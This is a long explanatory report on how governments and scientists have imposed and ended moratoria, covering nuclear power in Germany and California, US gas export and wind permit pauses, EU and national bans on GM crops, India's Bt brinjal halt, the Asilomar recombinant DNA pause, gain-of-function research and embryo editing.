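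The constitutional judges also held that parliament could speed up the phase-out in response to Fukushima even without new findings about the danger of German reactors. Hesse's ministry could not do the same, because parliament had limited the power it was using to cases of actual or suspected danger. A legislature can decide that the public should no longer tolerate a risk that experts consider unchanged, but an official usually has to show that the statute's conditions are met.

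### California's economic moratorium

California had halted new nuclear plants much earlier, in 1976, and its moratorium survived because the state did not claim that nuclear power was unsafe. The law set an unusually clear condition for ending the moratorium. The state's Energy Commission could not certify a new plant until it found that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste had been demonstrated and approved by the responsible federal agency. The state legislature could overrule such a finding.

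Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued that federal law pre-empted the moratorium, meaning it left the state no power to legislate on the subject. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, apart from a few powers it had given the states. A state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would therefore have been invalid. But states could still decide whether they needed more power stations and which kinds were worth building.

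California argued that its concern was cost. American reactors had accumulated some 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel, mostly in pools designed for short-term storage. If the pools filled up, the reactors might have to close, and customers would still be paying for power stations that produced nothing. Nobody could estimate the cost of permanent disposal until the federal government had chosen a method.

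The utilities had reasons to doubt this explanation. The legislature had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants to protect California's land and people. Voters rejected the measure in June 1976. Other laws in the same package referred openly to safety. The justices nevertheless accepted the state's professed economic purpose and unanimously upheld the moratorium.

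They also rejected the argument that California should judge each plant separately. The uncertainty about waste was the same for every plant, so one rule could cover them all. This helps explain why a blanket halt survived in court in California but not in the Gulf, where the rigs differed in their equipment and safety records and the government had not shown that they shared a fault. California's halt also came from a legislature, which did not have to satisfy the "arbitrary and capricious" test.

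Relying on expert evidence of danger would have hurt California's case by making the moratorium look more like safety regulation. Federal regulators thought construction could safely continue while the waste problem remained unsolved, but that didn't matter because California had decided that building reactors was a poor investment.

The ruling makes it easy for a state to get the result it wants by choosing the right justification. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but complained that the Court had given little useful guidance on pre-emption. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion that Justice John Paul Stevens joined, would have let states refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons as well. That would have allowed California to be open about its motives, but it would also have let any state overrule the federal regulator's judgement on safety.

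### Gas exports and wind farms

In January 2024 the Biden administration paused approvals of new liquefied natural gas exports to countries without a U.S. free-trade agreement so it could update its studies of how exports affect the climate and the economy. Sixteen states sued. On 1 July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2024), dismissed their claims against the president personally but granted a preliminary injunction against the pause.

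Judge James Cain criticised both the reasons for the pause and the department's power to impose it. He called the pause "completely without reason or logic" and cited "voluminous studies" of the benefits of gas exports, according to the West Virginia Record's *Federal judge halts Biden's LNG export ban*. This part of the ruling is open to question, because favourable studies do not show that a department is irrational to want newer ones, especially when exports have grown quickly.

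His other objection was stronger. The Natural Gas Act requires the department to approve exports unless it finds them against the public interest, and the department had stopped deciding applications without making that finding. Even an excellent new study would not have given it the power to pause applications while it waited for the results.

The ruling required the department to resume considering applications but did not require it to approve any, as E&E News' *Judge overturns Biden's LNG export pause* points out. The department published its updated study in December 2024. The Trump administration ended what remained of the pause the following month.

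President Trump imposed a much broader halt on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. He told agencies to stop issuing permits, leases and loans for onshore and offshore wind farms until they had completed a "comprehensive assessment". Seventeen states, the District of Columbia and a clean-energy association sued.

In *New York v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts threw out the halt on 8 December 2025. Judge Patti Saris described it as an indefinite moratorium. More than ten months after it began, the agencies could give no date for finishing the assessment. The Interior Department had held planning meetings and begun to compile information, and the fisheries service had "identified staff" to help. Meanwhile, one developer had cut its workforce and cancelled investments, and others were still paying rent on sites where they could not build.

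The agencies gave the judge hardly any scientific case to examine. Joselow's *Federal Judge Finds Trump's Halt on Wind Energy Is Illegal* reports that they conceded the president's instruction was the "sole factor" in their decision. Mondaq's *Federal Judge Vacates Trump Administration's Halt to Wind Energy Permitting* explains that they acknowledged no statute expressly required them to follow his rules on wind permits, while several statutes required them to process applications promptly.

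The government called the orders "interim", but Saris treated them as final decisions that a court could review because they had immediate consequences, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *New York v. Trump* (2025). If courts could not review interim orders, an agency could avoid review for years by never finishing its study.

Saris issued a final judgment, so she cancelled the halt outright instead of suspending it until a trial. The government gave notice of an appeal in February 2026 but dropped it in June without explaining why in its court filing, according to E&E News' *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*, so her decision stands.

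### Which defects could a better record repair?

| Halt | Problem with reasons or evidence | Problem with power or procedure | Would a better record have saved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf drilling, May 2010 | No justification for the 500-foot limit, the six months or the inclusion of all 33 rigs | None decisive; the law allowed suspensions for serious threats | Probably, especially for a narrower halt |
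| Biblis reactors, March 2011 | No specific danger identified | No proper hearing for RWE | Possibly, if the ministry had also heard RWE |
| California reactors, 1976 | None; the Court accepted the economic rationale | None, because the state avoided regulating safety | Not needed; evidence of danger could have harmed it |
| Gas exports, January 2024 | Weak reasons, in the judge's preliminary view | Probably contrary to the Natural Gas Act | Only in part |
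| Wind permits, January 2025 | No reason except the president's instruction | Conflict with duties to process applications | Only for a shorter, narrower pause |

Governments often impose moratoria just after an accident, when they have the least evidence, but the American test does not require them to wait for certainty. The Interior Department could have acknowledged in May 2010 that nobody knew why the blowout preventer had failed, shown which other rigs relied on similar equipment, and stopped those rigs until inspectors had tested them. The reviewers might well have supported such a halt.

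Officials can also replace a hurried first order once they know more. The Reactor Safety Commission's findings came too late to justify Hesse's March 2011 order, but before the three-month moratorium ended. The ministry could have given RWE a hearing in the meantime and issued a new order based on the weaknesses the commission had found. It would still have had to persuade a court that poor protection against a crashing aircraft was a danger in the legal sense, and not merely a risk that Germany had accepted when it licensed the plant.

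## What happened when Europe's halt on genetically modified crops met favourable safety assessments?

The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods between October 1998 and 2004, although its own scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several awaiting approval. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the halt in 2006, and French and EU judges later ruled against national bans on a maize that the EU had already approved. France has nevertheless grown almost none of that maize since 2008. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to refuse a GM crop without claiming that it is dangerous.

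### How the halt worked

The halt came about through the EU's approval procedure, which *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes. A company applied to one member state, whose specialists assessed the product. If another state objected, an EU scientific committee assessed it again and the European Commission drafted a decision. Member states' representatives voted on the draft, and if they fell short of the required majority, it went to the Council, where national ministers vote. If the ministers also failed to agree within three months, the Commission could approve the product. The state that had received the application then had to give its written consent. The procedure as a whole had no time limit.

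In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The five countries held 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The Commission could have overcome the deadlock, but did not until 2004. Meanwhile, states kept asking applicants for more information, and in some cases the national authority withheld its consent after a product had passed every other stage.

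The five countries had set a clearer condition for ending the halt than most sponsors of a moratorium do, and the EU met it in late 2003, when the new rules were in place. But the condition was about legislation, so no safety assessment could satisfy it. For example, the EU's Scientific Committee on Plants gave favourable opinions on two types of Monsanto cotton in 1998, but the EU approved neither during the halt.

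Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg also banned particular products that the EU had already approved. EU law let a state do this provisionally if new information gave it grounds to consider a product dangerous. The Commission and the EU's scientists reviewed all nine bans and found none of them justified. The six countries kept the bans anyway, and the Commission did not take them to court.

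### What the trade panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO in 2003. They relied mainly on the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers trade restrictions meant to protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as unsafe food and pests. Article 5.1 requires governments to base these restrictions on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional restrictions, under four conditions:

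1. There is too little scientific evidence for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The government bases the restriction on the relevant information it does have.
3. It looks for the further information that a fuller assessment would need.
4. It reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

Uncertain evidence alone does not meet the first condition. Scientists may have plenty of data on a crop and still disagree about how much it harms butterflies. A government can then carry out a risk assessment that describes the disagreement, so it has to follow Article 5.1.

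The EU denied that there had been a moratorium, but a WTO panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The complainants wanted the panel to treat the moratorium as a health restriction, which would have required the EU to have a risk assessment covering GM products as a group. The panel instead treated it as a decision about how to run the approval procedure. Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment, therefore did not apply, and the panel found that the moratorium had broken only the EU's duty to complete approvals without "undue delay". The EU had also broken that duty in 24 of the 27 individual applications the panel examined.

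Sungjoon Cho, a law professor, questions this reasoning in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law. The panel accepted that the EU's approval law was a health measure, so it could have treated the halt as an application of that law. It would then have had to decide whether the science supported the halt. Cho is right that the panel avoided this harder question, but the panel's description of the halt fits what had happened, because the EU had failed to decide on the crops rather than rejected them as dangerous.

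The panel did not think scientific uncertainty was enough to justify postponing a decision, because an uncertain government can still reject a product, or approve it for a limited time or with conditions. It accepted that a general suspension might be justified in other circumstances, such as if new evidence cast doubt on all GM products at once. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* also stresses that the ruling does not make every moratorium on GM crops unlawful.

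The national bans were health restrictions, so the panel did apply Article 5.1 to them, and found that none was based on a risk assessment. The EU argued that the bans were provisional measures under Article 5.7. The panel rejected this because the EU's own committees had already assessed the products, which showed there was enough evidence for a risk assessment.

The favourable assessments therefore damaged the case for the bans because the panel ruled that governments could not claim to lack the evidence for an assessment when their own scientists had completed one. The panel did not rule that the committees were right about safety. An unfavourable assessment would also have ruled out Article 5.7, but it would have given the bans a basis under Article 5.1.

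This reasoning is harsh on a government that believes the first assessment missed something. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, was more flexible in a 2008 ruling on hormones in beef. It accepted that new studies can call previously sufficient evidence into question and make it insufficient. Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, conclude that the rulings on Article 5.7 have balanced precaution against trade obligations, but not smoothly or consistently.

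The EU did not appeal the WTO panel's ruling. It had started approving GM products again in 2004, so it expected the ruling to have no practical effect. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium* points out that the panel had not considered whether GM products were safe, and that the EU remained free to assess them before approval.

### France bans MON810 three times

MON810 is a maize that Monsanto modified to produce an insecticide against the corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalks. The EU approved it in April 1998, after Monsanto applied through France. By 2013 it was the only GM crop grown in the EU, mainly on some 114,000 hectares in Spain, according to Inf'OGM (2013), a French group that monitors GM crops.

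In January 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy promised to ban the maize if a new advisory committee had serious doubts about it. The next day its chairman, Senator Jean-François Le Grand, announced that the committee had "serious doubts". Twelve of its 15 scientists protested that their opinion did not use those words. They had listed new findings that needed further study, such as how far the pollen travels and how the maize affects other insects. The agriculture minister nevertheless prohibited cultivation on 7 February.

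The engineers who advised on the Gulf drilling moratorium had also complained that officials added to their work a conclusion the engineers had not reached. The wording mattered even more in France, because Sarkozy had said in advance what the committee would have to find. Once the chairman had used the required wording, Sarkozy could present the ban as following expert advice.

In October 2008 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM products for the EU, concluded that France had supplied no new evidence to justify its ban. France kept the ban, and Monsanto and others challenged it in court. In September 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that France had used the wrong emergency procedure. The correct one required evidence of a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment.

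France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled the ban on 28 November 2011. *OGM : le Conseil d'État décide l'annulation du moratoire sur le maïs Mon810* (Noisette and Verriere, 2011) reports that the minister had no power to impose it because he had not proved a particularly high level of risk. When the court's independent legal adviser recommended annulment in October, *Conseil d'Etat et OGM* (Noisette, 2011) described the grounds as formal rather than substantive. This description is only partly right, because the minister would have had the power if his evidence had been stronger.

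France had a better argument for its second ban, imposed in March 2012. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, EFSA had identified a risk that pests would become resistant to the insecticide and that more butterflies of certain species would die. EFSA believed farmers could manage these risks, for example by planting strips of ordinary maize to slow the spread of resistance, but the 1998 approval did not require any such measures. France was in the same position as a country that had a favourable review of fracking but had not yet written the recommended safeguards into its licences.

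The Conseil d'État annulled this ban too, in August 2013, because France had shown neither urgency nor a serious risk. That was a reasonable reading of the emergency rule, which was not designed for slow and manageable problems. The obvious remedy was to add the missing conditions to the approval. The EU could have done so when it considered Monsanto's 2008 application to renew the approval. But four years after the application, the Commission had still not decided, and the old approval remained valid.

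A third ban followed in 2014, and the Conseil d'État annulled it in April 2016. These defeats made little difference to farmers. After the November 2011 ruling, the government imposed a new ban before the next spring's sowing. The August 2013 ruling came months after sowing, and ministers had another ban ready by the spring. The government had promised in September 2012 to maintain the moratorium, almost a year before the court ruled on the evidence for it. A different opinion from EFSA would probably not have changed its mind.

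### When is precaution enough?

Italy's ban on MON810 maize raised the question of whether a government could rely on the precautionary principle alone. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban and submitted studies by two national research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but asked EFSA to examine the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July, before EFSA had reported. In September EFSA said it had found no new evidence to justify emergency measures. Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers grew the maize despite the ban, and Italy prosecuted them.

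In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that precaution alone was not enough to justify a ban on an approved GM crop. Under general EU food law, authorities may act provisionally if an assessment identifies possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty remains. The standard for approved GM products is stricter. It must be "evident" that the product is likely to pose a "serious" risk, and this requires new evidence based on reliable data. If the Commission has not acted, a state may impose an emergency ban and keep it until the EU decides, but national courts can check whether the ban meets the stricter standard.

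The judges justified the difference by noting that an approved GM crop has already been through a safety assessment, whereas the general standard also covers foods that nobody has assessed. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains the result as pre-emption, meaning that once the EU has approved a crop, EU law limits what a state may do about its risks. The utilities had invoked the same doctrine against California's nuclear moratorium.

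Approval therefore shifts the burden of proof from the company, which had to show that its crop was safe, to any government that wants to stop the crop, which has to show that it is dangerous. This makes sense if the original assessment was thorough and is still up to date, but it is less convincing for an approval from 1998 that the EU should have reviewed after ten years.

### Refusing a crop without calling it dangerous

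In March 2015, Directive 2015/412 gave EU governments two ways to keep a GM crop out of their fields. A government can ask, without giving reasons, for its territory to be excluded from the approval, and the exclusion takes effect unless the company objects within 30 days. If the company objects, the government can still restrict the crop on "compelling grounds", which include land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, and keeping GM material out of other produce. The restriction must be proportionate and must not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment. For example, a minister could argue for restricting MON810 because it would harm the country's organic farmers, but not because EFSA was wrong about butterflies.

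In 2015, 17 countries, along with regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom, asked to be excluded from the approval of MON810 maize, and Monsanto did not object. France was one of the 17, so farmers there still could not grow the maize after the country lost its third case in April 2016 (Inf'OGM, 2016).

Critics consider the directive a retreat from science. A government may refuse a crop because voters dislike it, even after EU specialists have spent years assessing it. Farmers such as Fidenato lose a way of controlling a pest and cannot regain it by producing evidence, because the refusal does not depend on evidence. The policy also looks inconsistent, since European livestock eat large quantities of imported GM soya, which the directive does not affect.

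Defenders of the directive can reply that it protects the science. EU specialists still assess the risks, and governments are not allowed to contradict them. Before 2015, a minister who wanted to keep GM maize out for the sake of small farms had to claim that it was dangerous, and so had an incentive to exaggerate the evidence, as the French government did in 2008. Whether a country wants a certain kind of farming is a legitimate political question that EFSA can't answer. California's nuclear moratorium survived partly because the state had based it on costs instead of safety.

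The reply succeeds as a defence of the science, but the directive has done less to make governments open about their values. The 17 countries did not have to justify their exclusions. A government must state its aims and defend them as proportionate only if the company objects, so how well such reasons would hold up in court is largely unknown. The exclusions also have no set condition for ending, which makes them closer to bans than to moratoria.

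The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that crops produced with new genomic techniques, which include gene editing, fall under the GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to divide these crops into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most GM rules, including the risk assessment, and governments could not prohibit them. Other plants would still need approval, and governments could still prohibit their cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide would always fall into this stricter category. Under the agreed text, the regulation would apply two years after it enters into force, so the existing GM rules still cover gene-edited crops at the end of 2026.

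### India overrules its regulator

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops. India's most prominent moratorium, on Bt brinjal, had plenty of domestic causes, however. Bt brinjal is an aubergine that the Indian company Mahyco modified to produce an insecticide similar to the one in MON810. In October 2009 the government's Genetic Engineering Approval Committee endorsed commercial cultivation on the advice of an expert panel, although a few of its members dissented.

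The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings in seven cities, which thousands of people attended. On 9 February 2010 he imposed a moratorium, arguing that scientists disagreed, that the safety tests relied too heavily on the company, that several state governments objected and that India had no urgent need for the crop. He was also concerned about the many local varieties of brinjal, since India is one of the places where the plant was first domesticated.

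Ramesh was more open than the French government had been. He published his reasons and acknowledged that he was departing from his regulator's advice. Further research could address some of his concerns, such as the need for independent tests, so a temporary halt was a sensible response to those concerns.

Ramesh's condition for lifting the moratorium was harder to meet. It required independent studies to establish Bt brinjal's long-term safety to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals, and scientists could not guarantee that the public would be satisfied. In September 2010 six Indian science academies recommended a limited release of the crop. Their report did little to build confidence, because critics soon found that part of it had been copied from an article by a supporter of GM crops. The academies issued a corrected version that reached the same conclusion, but the moratorium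 was still in force 15 years after Ramesh imposed it.

Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal in 2013, and its farmers began growing it the next year. In a later randomised trial there, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues found that farmers who grew it had higher yields and used less pesticide. These results suggest that India's moratorium has been costly for its farmers. The trial was not designed to answer the questions about long-term health and local varieties.

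## When have scientists themselves called for a pause, and who decided when it ended?

In 1974 a group of scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments, and seven months later scientists voted to resume most of them. Scientists have since called for pauses on making viruses more dangerous, on altering inherited human DNA and on building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. In these later cases, mostly either governments have decided whether to stop or resume the work, or no one has had clear responsibility for deciding.

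| Activity | Who imposed or proposed the halt | Condition for ending it | Who ended it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Eleven scientists | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at Asilomar, 1975 |
| Riskier recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council | A review by local citizens | City council, 1977 |
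| Making influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014 | US government, after some scientists had urged restraint | A new policy, informed by a risk and benefit study | US government, 2017 |
| Births from edited embryos, 2019 | Eighteen scientists and ethicists | A fixed period, then national conditions | Each country for itself |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Thirty-eight scientists | Compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous | Nobody named |
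| Use of solar geoengineering, 2024 | The European Commission's scientific advisers | None fixed, but a review every five to ten years | EU institutions and governments |

### Eleven scientists ask for a halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into DNA that could multiply inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called him to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work.

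Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 researchers discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. At a conference in June 1973 Herbert Boyer reported that he and his colleagues had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

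His committee published its answer as a letter in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells. The signatories had done only what the Red Book calls hazard identification, and they acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

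The halt would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Containment mattered because an organism that can't escape needs less study than one that can. The signatories also asked for an international meeting early the following year, at which the pause would be reviewed.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Compliance was fairly easy because the halt was short, it covered only some of the work, and the people asking for it included leaders of the field who were giving up experiments of their own.

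### "The pause is over"

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg chose the final list of guests, and his fellow organiser David Baltimore told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

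- **Minimal risk:** the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench.
- **Low risk:** no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets.
- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out of the room, and bacteria with a weakened ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
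- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, and rigorously tested bacteria that can grow only in the laboratory.

The minimal rules, for example, let a scientist combine DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature. DNA from birds or mammals required moderate containment because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments remained off limits, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

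The conference's most important idea was to use weakened bacteria. Bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory remain safe after a careless mistake, whereas physical barriers depend on people following procedures. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led the session on this idea, and one group of scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

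On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Shortly afterwards, only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson had wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions, and Maxine Singer, another organiser, had asked him what had changed in six months.

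Scientists had learned little more about the danger. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals. The first condition for ending the pause was therefore unmet. The conference relied on the second, containment, although the best weakened bacteria were still being developed.

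The participants mostly avoided repeating the mistake of treating a promised safeguard as one already in place, because they made the safeguard a condition of each experiment. A scientist who needed weakened bacteria had to wait until they existed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had pressed for this rule for work on animal viruses in a one-person minority report. His working group had at first thought existing precautions were enough for most such work, but it endorsed biological barriers a day later.

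### From a show of hands to federal rules

The scientists had no authority to bind anyone. The day after the Asilomar conference, an NIH committee adopted their provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The agency then spent 16 months writing detailed guidelines, consulting biologists and specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. NIH (1976) announced on 23 June that the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

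The guidelines gave each type of permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). At biological level EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to maintain the foreign DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory. If one bacterium in 1,000 also escaped the physical barriers, and the two failures were independent, only about one in 100 billion would both escape and maintain the foreign DNA.

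As NIH director, Fredrickson issued the guidelines before the agency had finished its environmental impact statement because he considered it most urgent to let research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The Asilomar rules already allowed research to continue, but with weaker safeguards, so waiting for the statement would have kept those safeguards in force for longer.

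Much of the risk assessment came after the pause. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the Asilomar decision by the lack of later disasters, because the participants could not have known how things would turn out. He is right about whether they decided well, but the later record is still evidence of how great the danger was, especially because no disaster followed when NIH loosened the rules.

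### Cambridge sets up a citizens' board

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). In July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. Both universities complied, and the council later extended it by three months.

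The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed local residents who were not research scientists to review the research, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side.

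Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. Its members had to examine the federal safeguards, how compliance would be monitored, and what would happen in an accident such as a fire. They heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under extra conditions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it, both praised the board's work.

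The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none, with the mayor joining the majority under protest, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to:

- use EK2 bacteria, or safer ones, in every P3 experiment
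- test the modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in laboratory workers, including in their intestines
- report unusual illnesses among workers to the city's health commissioner
- include a member of the public with no ties to the institution on its safety committee.

The city prohibited anything more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. A new local committee would inspect laboratories, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close their labs.

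Time's *DOOMSDAY* called these standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones. That is a fair description of the laboratory precautions, but it misses how much the ordinance improved enforcement. The NIH guidelines bound the agency's own laboratories and those it funded, while the Cambridge ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, including any a private company might open.

The citizens reached much the same scientific conclusion as the Asilomar participants and added rules about who would check compliance. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the resulting ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored biotechnology firms in Cambridge. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also credits local regulation around Boston with enabling commercial work. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance can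 explain only part of the industry's presence. Still, Cambridge's experience is evidence against the assumption that a halt and strict local rules must drive industry out of a city.

### A funding pause on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus more contagious or deadly, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, after an outcry, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. They ended it themselves a year later, except in countries whose governments had not yet settled the rules.

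The US government's pause of October 2014 followed accidents in its own laboratories. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. A group of scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, urged colleagues to curtail experiments that could create pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks objectively. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing precautions were enough to do the work safely.

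Published estimates of the danger differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that one laboratory working for one year on such a virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated that such accidents were likely to occur at his own laboratory less than once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from general records of infections in high-containment laboratories, whereas Fouchier allowed for the particular protections at his, including vaccinated staff. The general record may exaggerate the danger at a very good laboratory, but Fouchier's figure relies on several safeguards never failing together, and the accidents of 2014 happened at a respected institution.

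NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Its analysts completed a report of more than 1,000 pages in 2016. They had too little data on human error in laboratories to confidently estimate the absolute chance of an outbreak, and concentrated on comparing modified viruses with natural ones. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, used the study to conclude that only a small share of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not adequately cover all of that share.

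NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals that might create enhanced pandemic viruses before funding them. The pause had always been due to end once a new policy was in place, so the government did not have to resolve the dispute over probabilities. Critics mainly objected to the procedure's secrecy and reach. The department did not name its reviewers, and over the next five years funding agencies sent them only a handful of projects. Even if reviewers assess every proposal they receive well, the procedure may offer little protection when officials rarely refer any.

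The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and to stop funding such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. NIH identified dozens of projects for possible suspension that summer. The White House had 120 days to produce the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. Researchers complained that the order's definition was too vague to tell which experiments it covered. Officials had set a condition for ending the pause but, unlike in 2014, had not commissioned a study to collect new evidence.

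### Did conditional approval weaken restraint on editing embryos?

Unlike gene edits to a patient's blood cells, edits to an embryo can pass to later generations because they change almost every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

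In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took a more permissive position, concluding that clinical trials might be permitted after much more research, but only under strict criteria. Parents would have to lack reasonable alternatives, the edit would have to prevent a serious disease, and doctors could only convert a harmful gene to a version already common in healthy people. The committee also required independent oversight, openness, and plans to follow the children and their descendants. It asked for continuing public participation but no longer required a consensus before trials began.

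In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He defended himself partly by claiming to have followed guidance on human genome editing, but his experiment failed several of its criteria. Doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. He had not reproduced the natural gene variant known to protect against the virus, and the editing was incomplete. Chinese investigators later found that he had used forged ethics documents, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

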